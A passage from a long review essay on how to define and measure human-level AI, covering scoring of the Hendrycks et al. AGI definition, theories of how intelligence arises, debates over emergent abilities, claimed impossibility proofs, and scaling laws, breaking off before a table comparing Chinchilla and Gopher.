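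Developers can partly make up for a model's inability to store memories by giving it a very long input or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues called this use of one strength to cover another weakness a "capability contortion". They argued that long inputs are expensive, strain the model's attention and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That is a prediction about what will work in practice, and it could be wrong.

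A machine could also score 100% and still fall short of what many people expect of AGI. It might be unable to do many jobs, because the tests leave out physical skills and most specialist know-how. The group said it was defining human-level AI, not AI that could replace the workforce. Its illustrative tests are in English. A person grades the answers, so two graders can give different totals.

### What an average hides

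GPT-5's total is the sum of its ten scores: 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. Because the scores are added, a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory would score 90%, which sounds close to human level, although a person with that profile would have severe amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a similar example and recommended reporting the whole profile along with the total.

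A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5, which scores 0 on storage, would get 0% instead of 57%. If its storage score rose to 3 out of 10 and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise to 60% and the geometric mean to about 54%. Neither seems right as a measure of progress. The ordinary average barely reflects the change that matters most to someone who needs a system with a memory, and the geometric mean gives GPT-5 the same score as a machine that can do nothing.

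Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise that covers a whole range of averages. The generalised mean of *n* scores *s* is

AGIₚ = ((1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

At *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak domains lower the result more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and at *p* = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak domains even more. Fourati averaged the results for values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 24%.

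These numbers depend on some arbitrary choices. Fourati gave GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58%, one point above the published total. He also replaced every zero with a tiny positive number, so he reported a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of 0%. If he had used a number a thousand times smaller, the 16% would have been about 8%. The range of *p* also matters, because negative values bring the score of any system with a zero close to 0%. By the same method, a system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get about 38%. Fourati pointed out that 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, but percentages from two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

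Fourati's main argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. He held that abilities depend on one another, so that reasoning needs working memory and learning needs durable long-term memory. The evidence in people is that test scores correlate and that limits on working memory can hold back reasoning. The evidence for machines is less clear. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, so a machine can do well in mathematics without long-term storage, at least in a short test. The dependence is more plausible for long tasks. Someone who forgot each day's work overnight could still solve an exam problem, but would struggle to run a six-month project without very good notes.

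In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Brett Reynolds (2025) objected to the equal weights, arguing that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, whereas a system that keeps nothing cannot build on its experience. He therefore wanted to give more weight to abilities that support others, and suggested weights based mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with *g* in people. But his illustrative weights lower storage from 10% to 7%, contrary to his own example, and give reasoning 14%. They would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%. Reynolds acknowledged that correlations in people are only a stand-in for knowing which abilities matter causally, and the lower weight for storage shows that they can be a poor one.

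Reynolds's proposal for testing over time is more promising. Testers would teach a system something new, then start fresh sessions after one, three and seven days to check how much it still knew without access to the earlier conversation. Reynolds worried that reasoning scores might also collapse after a day's delay. That is unlikely for a model with frozen weights, because the model doesn't change between sessions, so the delay would mainly test memory. He did not run the tests, and his figures are made up for illustration.

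### Whether a definition has to come first

Different definitions of intelligence lead to different judgements of the travel-claims assistant that relies on a daily file of corrections, and these judgements can all be correct at once. Under universal intelligence, nothing is missing from its handling of claims as long as it makes no further mistakes, because it then earns the full reward. Under Chollet's definition, the judgement depends on how many corrections it needed. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, it still has a serious gap if the file counts as a workaround.

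Legg and Veness thought that the field needed a more precise definition of intelligence before it could measure progress reliably. Nguyen (2026) supports this view in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that concepts determine what researchers try to explain and what they accept as evidence. Without a shared concept of intelligence, each research programme judged its progress by its own standards, and what counted as intelligence shifted whenever machines mastered a task that had seemed to require it. Critics can therefore always claim that something else is missing, even when a company claims to have closed the gap.

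The history of AI supports the view that research can progress without an agreed definition of intelligence. The workshop proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence" did not define intelligence, and researchers went on to build chess programs, translation systems and chatbots without agreeing on a definition. Similarly, physicists used thermometers for about two centuries before thermodynamics gave them a satisfactory definition of temperature, and biologists still have no agreed definition of life. An early definition can even do harm if it directs everyone's effort towards the wrong thing.

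Nguyen does not expect a universal definition to emerge, since one collection already lists about 70. He suggests treating intelligence as a set of features that vary by degree, including learning, planning, knowledge and efficiency, and saying which one is meant. Geoffrey Hinton considers today's language models intelligent, while LeCun has said that current systems are not even as smart as a house cat. Nguyen argues that such judgments differ partly because they concern different features. Naming the feature would clear up some disputes, but people who agreed on the features could still disagree about whether a model really plans, and only experiments could settle that.

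Early physicists could tell that one room was warmer than another without a theory of heat, but they needed thermometers that gave consistent readings. Similarly, researchers don't have to define intelligence to find out whether a model remembers on Friday what it was taught on Monday. They need an agreed test of memory, including a rule about whether the model may use notes. Claims that current systems lack a particular ability therefore don't require a general definition of intelligence.

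Claims that human-level AI needs a particular ability depend on what "human-level" means, so a definition can settle them without any evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues made long-term storage one of the ten domains in their definition, so a machine without it cannot score 100%, however well it does everything else. Citing their definition to show that AGI requires long-term memory only repeats their choice of domains. To show that the requirement is more than a convention, researchers would have to find tasks that people can do but a machine without such a memory cannot, even with the best notes available.

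## Theories of how intelligence arises

A theory of how intelligence arises, unlike a definition, can give a reason to expect that a machine without a certain ability will fail at something. Much of the disagreement about scaling comes from five theories, which attribute intelligence respectively to prediction, reward, having a body, structure inherited from evolution, and language. Researchers often hold more than one, but the theories don't all imply the same things about what a language model can do.

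### Prediction and compression

Pretraining only trains a model to assign a high probability to the next token. Many defenders of scaling think this is much harder than it sounds. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, note that a model can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" just from which words occur together. But knowing some medicine helps to predict the word after "The patient's fever, headache and stiff neck suggest". On this view, the better the predictions have to be, the more a model has to represent what the text is about.

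Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same problem. A program that gives a token the probability *p* can store it in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of one quarter takes two bits. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the loss that pretraining minimises. A model with a lower loss could therefore store its training text in less space, not counting the model's own size. Finding the pattern behind the text saves space. For example, a table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, but the procedure that children learn, adding digit by digit and carrying, takes a few lines and also works for sums that never appeared in the training text.

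If this account is right, text alone can teach a model a lot about the world, including things nobody meant to teach it. Lupyan and colleagues offer some support for this with the example of pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Many researchers considered it a precondition for learning language, yet language models acquire it while they learn language.

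The weak point is that the loss doesn't count the size of the model. A network with hundreds of billions of weights has room for many special cases, so it may never need the short procedure. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a model has enough internal parts to match every detail of its data and needs no compact picture of the world. Supporters can reply that special cases stop helping as the text becomes more varied. The training data contains feelings, recipes and scientific findings, and Lupyan and colleagues think that a model which reduces its errors across all of these learns the structure that produced them. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of the structure a model learns.

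### Reward and experience

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Suppose an agent runs a market stall, and its only reward is the day's profit. To earn more, it has to estimate demand, remember which customers pay late, notice that rain keeps people at home, and bargain. It acquires memory and language because they raise its profit, even though nobody rewards it separately for either. The paper concludes, according to Wang's slides on it, that powerful reinforcement learners could be a solution to AGI.

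In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) applied this idea to language models. Reinforcement learners had already beaten people at Go, poker and StarCraft, but only in simulators with one precisely defined reward. Training on human text then gave language models a much broader range of skills, but Silver and Sutton say the field lost an agent's ability to discover things for itself. They want to combine that ability with the broader range of skills. Their example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematical proof system, which began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

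Silver and Sutton's best argument is a thought experiment. An agent that had learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that had learned from the people of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. An agent that only imitates people does no such testing, and becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Ratings by human experts don't solve the problem if the experts judge an answer before anyone has tried it. An expert who only reads a cake recipe may reject one that would have made a wonderful cake. Silver and Sutton would rather get feedback from someone who has baked the cake and eaten it.

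This account predicts that imitation will reach a competent human level in many fields and then stall, while training on consequences will go further. The large gains from reinforcement learning since early 2025 fit this prediction only partly, because they came mostly from tasks with answers that a program can check, unlike the cake problem.

Silver and Sutton criticize language models, but they think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation. They also count adaptation within a model's input as learning from experience, so the travel-claims assistant with its daily file of corrections could qualify without any change to its weights.

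TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objected that the 2021 hypothesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and that its proponents offered no specific evidence. The objection has some merit, because observing animals can hardly refute the hypothesis. After the fact, one can describe almost any animal ability as serving some reward. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how much experience is enough, which matters because almost any learner can succeed with unlimited practice.

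Another published response, *Scalar reward is not enough*, objects to reducing everything to a single number. Silver and Sutton consider a related worry, that an agent with one fixed reward could not serve users who want different things. They suggest adding a second network that chooses the reward to suit the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture when the user is dissatisfied. This helps steer the agent, but it doesn't answer the paper's objection because the network's output is still one number.

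### Acting through a body

AAAI's panel described embodied AI as a third tradition, opposed both to programs that work with explicit knowledge and to neural networks that learn from scratch, because these usually lack a body. Researchers in this tradition hypothesize that intelligence arises from continuing interaction between a body and a real environment, both in evolution and in each individual.

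The panel argued that passive systems typically learn correlations instead of causes. Someone who only watches the world will notice that barometers fall before storms, but may not be able to tell whether the falling needle causes the storm. Someone who can push the needle down will see that the weather stays the same. The panel added that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume everyone shares, and that watching videos doesn't teach an agent how to act. A language model should therefore describe the physical world fluently but make mistakes about what an action would do, and more text would not help much.

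But the panel concedes that a body is sufficient, not strictly necessary, for learning causal models, so the lack of one cannot by itself show that language models will never have causal knowledge. Another way to gain causal knowledge is to read about other people's experiments. A clinical trial is an intervention, and a reader can learn from the published result that a drug lowers blood pressure without giving it to anyone. Programs that write code can also learn what causes what by changing a line and running the code again.

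Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) took the opposite position in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from an August 2025 workshop. They hypothesised that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence, arguing that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies and that the behaviour of octopuses or chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of people. These examples show that embodied creatures can be intelligent, but not that a body is necessary, since they all also have cells and DNA, which few people would call necessary. The requirement is also weaker than it sounds because their definition of an embodied system includes simulated ones, so a simulated animal in a simulated world could meet it.

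The most direct objection to embodiment is that language models know many of the things they supposedly cannot learn without a body. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, even GPT-4 did well on general knowledge, which includes knowing that a falling glass bottle will break. Lupyan and colleagues also recommend a review that compares language models with people born blind, who learn much about how things look from what others say. Supporters of embodiment can answer that knowing a bottle will break is different from being able to catch it. Fellous and colleagues stress that a body must handle delays between sensing and acting, which forces it to predict at many timescales. This argument is strong for a robot that clears tables but much weaker for a machine that drafts contracts.

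### What evolution built in

Babies only a few months old tend to look longer when one solid object appears to pass through another, as if they had expected it to stop. Elizabeth Spelke and other developmental psychologists attribute such findings to "core knowledge", a small set of early expectations about objects, agents, number and space. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that machines need similar "start-up software", including an intuitive physics and an intuitive psychology. The learner would build causal models on these and reuse their parts for new problems. Lake and his co-authors took no position on whether infants are born with this software or learn it early, but in either case children have it before they try to learn a game or a new letter.

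They argued mainly from how much faster people learn than neural networks. A well-known network trained for about 924 hours of play on the Atari game Frostbite, while the professional player it was compared with had about two hours of practice. A person new to the game already expects that objects persist and that falling into water is bad, but the network had to learn even this from the pixels and the score. If they are right, general-purpose networks, including language models, will need far more data than people to reach the same level of skill.

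One argument against the view that intelligence needs inborn structure is Sutton's bitter lesson, that knowledge researchers build into a system helps at first but later limits its progress. Language was also thought to be one of the best cases for inborn structure. Lupyan and colleagues note that many researchers believed no system could learn language without specialised machinery, and that transformers, the networks behind language models, have none. The same architecture can learn to classify images. However, language models have read orders of magnitude more language than any person ever hears. Perhaps inborn structure is needed only to learn a language from as few words as a child hears. The obvious test is to train a network on only that many words.

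Evolution can also support the case for scaling over built-in concepts. Fellous and colleagues ask whether AI should start out with concepts of space, time, quantity and relations, but they also cite a 2024 argument by Cantlon and Piantadosi that uniquely human intelligence came from an expanded capacity for information. If a bigger general-purpose brain made the difference between people and other apes, human evolution looks rather like scaling up an AI model.

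### Language as a store of human concepts

Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language may be one of the things that make a system intelligent, whereas most theories treat it as something an intelligent system learns to use. Their central example is number words. Very few people, if any, could invent a system of words for exact quantities, but children pick one up as they learn to speak. Adults who have no number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live among people who count. A vocabulary contains thousands of such abstractions, which earlier generations worked out and which are much easier to learn than to reinvent. A network that learns to predict text also learns these abstractions.

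Their evidence about people comes from several kinds of study:

- Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people believe.
- Adults who lose language after a stroke do worse on some reasoning tests without words. They may fail to see, for example, that cherries and bricks are alike in colour.
- In experiments, people learn categories more easily when the categories have names, and find it harder to learn rules when something interferes with their use of language.

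The first two findings have other possible explanations. A child without a language also misses a lot of conversation and teaching, and a stroke can damage neighbouring parts of the brain. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but the effects they show are smaller than the transformation of thought the theory is about.

The main objection comes from brain imaging. Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues found that a network of brain areas responds when people hear or read sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or think about other people's beliefs. They concluded that language is for communication and that thought is independent of it. Lupyan and colleagues reply that grammar and pronunciation become specialised with practice, and that having its own brain areas doesn't show that language developed separately from thought. For instance, adults who lose language after a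 stroke can usually still reason about other people's beliefs, but they may have needed language to learn how. This reply reconciles the two sets of findings, but it also makes the theory harder to test in adults, because finding that they can do something without language is no longer evidence against it.

Based on this theory, Lupyan and colleagues expect that AI systems trained without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds. Testing this would require systematically comparing networks that learn from language with networks that learn only from other data.

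### Compatible accounts and opposite predictions

The prediction and language theories are compatible, since one describes a method of learning and the other describes unusually good material to learn from. The prediction and reward theories are also closer than the debate over language models makes them seem. Sutton wrote in lecture slides that "to know is to predict experience", and Silver and Sutton want agents to have a world model that predicts the results of their actions. They disagree with defenders of pretraining about what the learner should predict. Evolution fits with the reward theory if one thinks of it as a very long process of trial and error whose results each baby inherits. The reward and embodiment theories both require an agent that acts, but Silver and Sutton's agents don't need a body of their own, because they can act by running code or operating a telescope remotely.

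A few experiments could separate the accounts:

| Experiment | Success would count against | Failure would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Train a network on text alone and ask it to predict the results of actions nobody has described | The view that a body is necessary | Prediction and language |
| Train a large network to predict video and sensor readings, without any language, and test it on analogies and other people's beliefs | Language | Prediction |
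| Train a general-purpose network on no more data than a child receives | Inborn structure | None of the others, since none says that so little is enough |
| Train a network only to imitate human writing and see whether it makes discoveries that people have not | The claim that imitation has a ceiling | Strong versions of the prediction account |

The leading commercial systems cannot serve as any of these experiments, because when such a system does well, supporters of four of the five accounts can each claim some of the credit. Developers pretrain these systems on human text, improve them with rewards and connect them to tools, and many of the systems also learn from images.

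### The meanings of emergence

Nearly everyone in this debate says that intelligence "emerges" from something, and they use the word in at least three senses.

1. An ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.
2. A model has an ability that nobody trained it for.
3. A system has become organised in such a way that a much simpler description predicts its behaviour.

Complexity scientists use the third sense of emergence, and Krakauer and colleagues want AI researchers to adopt it. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of emergence. A computer program may suddenly become useful when its author adds the last loop, but nobody would say that its usefulness emerged.

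Emergence is hard to show in language models because they take in so much structure from human writing. Water's complexity arises from simple parts that follow simple rules, but an ability that surprises a language model's developers may be something the model learned from that writing. Krakauer and colleagues therefore think that test scores cannot establish emergence and that researchers have to find the simpler organisation inside the network. They consider the evidence for emergent abilities in language models provocative but incomplete.

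Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is extremely capable, but it cannot use a similarity between two of its functions to create a third. A gifted mathematician is often worse at arithmetic than a calculator but much better at finding one idea that covers many cases, such as the inverse square law, which describes gravity, electrostatics and sound. In their view, intelligence is doing "more with less" in this way, whereas language models do more with more. People can also pass such ideas on quickly. Both monkeys and people can learn a set of arbitrary pairings through long trial and error, which produces a characteristic pattern of activity in the hippocampus. A person who is told the rule in a sentence can develop the same pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated an equivalent in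 a language model.

Krakauer and colleagues' case against language models is weaker where it relies on the models' internal complexity. They quote Anthropic's researchers on the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. But a recording of every neuron in a mathematician's brain would look complicated too, and that wouldn't make her ideas any less economical. The relevant question is whether a model uses the same few concepts across many problems. Like Chollet, they may also be treating efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence. A machine that matched people at every cognitive task by brute capability would be human-level AI, even if they declined to call it intelligent.

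### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The first sense of emergence started a long dispute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that appeared only in larger models. For three-digit addition, a typical case, Krakauer and colleagues cite scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If abilities really appear this way, nobody can tell from today's models what the next ones will lack.

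A model's failure on a test may not mean that its design lacks a necessary ingredient. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture or training objective, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without that redesign, using about three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and roughly eight times as much computing in training.

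In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the sudden jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and each step independently succeeds with probability *q*, the model completes the task with probability *q*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
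|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.99 adds less than one correct step on average, but it raises full success from 35% to 90%. The weakest model in the table gets half the steps right, yet it would most likely score zero on a test with 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real steps are not independent, but the curves they calculated by assuming independence resembled the published ones.

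Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on GPT-3 models of different sizes. Larger models seemed to acquire four-digit addition suddenly when only fully correct answers counted, but the same answers showed steady improvement when scored by the number of wrong digits. With many more test questions, even the smallest model got the whole answer right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced sudden "abilities" in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

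Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that the loss on six tasks improved even while accuracy stayed near chance, but they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks. However, those tasks have a threshold too, because with two options, a model gets no credit when it gives the right one a probability of 0.49 and full credit at 0.51. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored multiple-choice tasks for LaMDA, a family of Google models, with a measure based on the probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

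*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used the same kind of continuous measure on two broad tests of knowledge, MMLU and C-Eval, and found that performance still began to improve only once a model's pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, however the answers are scored. This proves that genuine jumps are possible, but not that the jumps in the published curves were genuine. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out genuine jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

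Even if some jumps in performance are real, a score of zero on an all-or-nothing test is poor evidence that a model lacks an essential ability, since it may be getting most of the steps right. The firm with the travel claims still needs all ten steps to be right before it can pay anyone. But a forecaster who measures single steps can see improvement years before the firm does, and can estimate when the assistant will become useful, as long as accuracy on each step keeps rising with scale.

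## Proofs and scaling laws on whether more data and computing can be enough

That forecast depends on accuracy continuing to rise with scale. Some theorists claim to have proved that no amount of data and computing can raise it to human level. People who expect steady gains rely instead on scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the performance of existing models.

### A claimed proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

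One detailed attempt at a proof is by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her data are pairs of a situation and something a person did in it, drawn from a distribution D. She has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, such that

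Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation drawn from D and written as a string of n bits.
- A(s) is what the program does in that situation.
- B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

This is a very low bar. If people might show five of 100 possible behaviours, a program that picks at random succeeds 5% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program needs to do only slightly better. Her method may fail on most runs, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too fast either.

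Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. With 100 bits, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million of them. One that doubles its work with every extra bit takes about 10³⁰, which no computer will ever finish. Van Rooij and her co-authors argue that Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable, and they do so by connecting it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone supplies samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but a good cipher shows why it isn't, since its output looks random to anyone without the key even though a short program with the key predicts it perfectly. Shuichi Hirahara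 proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The rest of the argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a fast method could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its samples to the method, as if the inputs were situations and the answers were behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
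4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the fast method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded from this that any AI built in the next few decades would be a "decoy" that deviates from human behaviour in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They applied the result to single capacities such as language and perception as well as to whole minds. They also thought that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because a tractable way of making the parts and joining them would be a tractable way of making the whole.

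### The assumption about the data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found the weak point in the second step. The proof uses D to mean the distribution of human behaviour when it describes Dr. Ingenia's task, but any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly when it does the mathematics. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the output of a cipher. Feeding it Perfect-vs-Chance samples would then not show which case holds, so the proof would not reach a contradiction.

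Human behaviour is much more orderly than an arbitrary distribution. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have edges, surfaces and objects. The proof doesn't use these facts or any others about people, so the same steps would prove that labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, is intractable too. But neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The proof would also make it intractable to learn whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey, an example Guerzhoy adds because success at it can't be dismissed as a fluke.

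Before the objection was made, van Rooij had stressed that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample from quickly. This is the nearest thing to a reply, but Guerzhoy answers that such distributions can still include strings no human would ever produce. One could also try to repair the proof by noting that people with pen and paper can carry out more or less any algorithm, including ciphers, so human behaviour does contain the hard cases. This doesn't help much either. If the data include the person's intermediate steps, learning gets easier. If the key is secret, no other human can predict the person's output, so we would hardly call a machine less than human for failing to predict it.

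The paper also describes its intractability result as a lower bound, on the grounds that Dr. Ingenia's job is easier than a real engineer's, so the real job must be at least as hard. But the paper makes Dr. Ingenia's job harder in one respect, by requiring a method that works for any distribution. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article that accuses AI research of confusing its artefacts with minds, still relies on the result without answering this objection.

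The surviving result is a theorem that, under standard assumptions about complexity, no fast method can learn every function that a short, fast program computes. Computer scientists had known roughly this since the 1980s. It is still a useful correction to the popular argument that because the brain is a kind of computer, we will be able to build one by training, since a program can exist without any practical way of finding it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, and he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Proving that human behaviour isn't learnable would require a mathematical description of it, which cognitive science is nowhere near having.

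### Other attempts at impossibility

Most of the famous arguments against language models would need the same missing description. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts them by what they claim about human-level language:

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| No computer can produce it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
| A computer could, but not in any feasible time | Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires working out which facts are relevant |
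| A language model could represent it, but not learn it from feasible amounts of data | LeCun's argument about world models |
| A language model cannot even represent it | The comparison of language models to tables of common word sequences |
| It is not a computation at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that text without grounding cannot teach meaning |

A surprising number of the arguments that more data and computing won't be enough are claims about learning. LeCun's is a good example. A large enough network could in principle represent a world model, so the disagreement is over whether it can learn one from text. Experiments can therefore address much of the dispute, but the answer may change with the training data.

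Guerzhoy also makes a more general argument against claims of intractability. Physical processes on Earth produced human beings, so if producing a creature with human language is intractable, either a basic conjecture of computer science (that P ≠ NP) is false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. I find the second option hard to take seriously, but the argument is weaker against a claim that one particular route is intractable, such as imitating a dataset of human behaviour. Evolution did not take that route, and it had billions of years and no fixed target. Children inherit what it produced.

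Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible because people and their surroundings are complex systems that no model we can build will capture. Such systems are "non-ergodic", which means roughly that even a very long record of the past may not represent the future. Some critics reply that a neural network can approximate practically any function, or that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Landgrebe and Smith are right to reject this reply, since those results, too, show only that a suitable program exists. But a machine doesn't need an exact model of an open-ended world to do as well in it as people do, since people have no such model either. A doctor, for example, treats patients without being able to predict the course of each illness. To prove AGI impossible, one would have to identify something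 that lets the doctor manage and that no machine could acquire, and showing that the world is complex does not identify it.

### No free lunch and the big world

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that general intelligence is impossible. Suppose a learner has seen nine of ten objects, each labeled "yes" or "no", and must guess the label of the tenth. For every rule that fits the nine and gives "yes" for the tenth, another fits them and gives "no". Averaged over all possible rules, every learner is right half the time, including one that always guesses against the pattern.

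The theorems therefore rule out a learner that beats the others on every conceivable problem, but not one that does well on all the problems people face, because the average gives as much weight to patternless worlds as to ours. They imply that, however much data it has, a successful learner needs an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some patterns over others) that suits the world it works in. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that a preference for simplicity can suit many different problems, because very different kinds of real data share simple structure. They add that neural networks tend to prefer simple patterns even before training.

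A better bias can also replace an enormous amount of data. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of examples a single undivided network needs tends to grow with the number of dimensions along which a task varies. On controlled tests, a network divided into modules that match the parts of the task can learn from a constant number of examples. But this requires someone to know the parts, and for most human work nobody does. Guerzhoy allows that we may never find a good enough bias for AGI, but no theorem proves that we won't.

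Javed and Sutton (2024) give a different reason to doubt that a model could ever be enough once it has finished training. In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*, they propose that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't perceive all of it or store the right action for every situation. Bigger computers may not change this, because other people's computers are part of the world and get bigger too.

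Suppose a robot walks through a million rooms, each with its own fixed temperature, and has to predict the temperature of the next one. It can store only one number. If it learns once and stops, the best number is the average temperature of all the rooms. If it keeps updating the number as it walks, it predicts better, because neighbouring rooms tend to have similar temperatures. Continuing to learn helps here even though no room's temperature ever changes. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) demonstrated this effect in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, using a toy problem and the game of Go.

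The example supports adaptation, but not necessarily in the weights, since a language model could adapt by reading the last few temperatures in its input. The hypothesis is also unproven. It is very plausible for a household robot, but less so for an assistant that handles travel claims under a ten-page policy.

### What a scaling law predicts

None of these arguments shows that scaling must fail, so it is worth looking at what it delivers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss falls smoothly as its size, data and computing grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) then trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted a formula to the results:

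L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is now the number of tokens in the training text, and L is the average loss per token. E is the irreducible loss, which remains even for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because nobody can know which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data.

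The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from a graph in the original paper and reported in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published formula fitted them badly. Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The size term is 482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 ≈ 0.082. The data term is 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.075. Adding the irreducible 1.817 gives a loss of about 1.974. The table compares this with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that took a similar amount of computing, and with two imaginary models:

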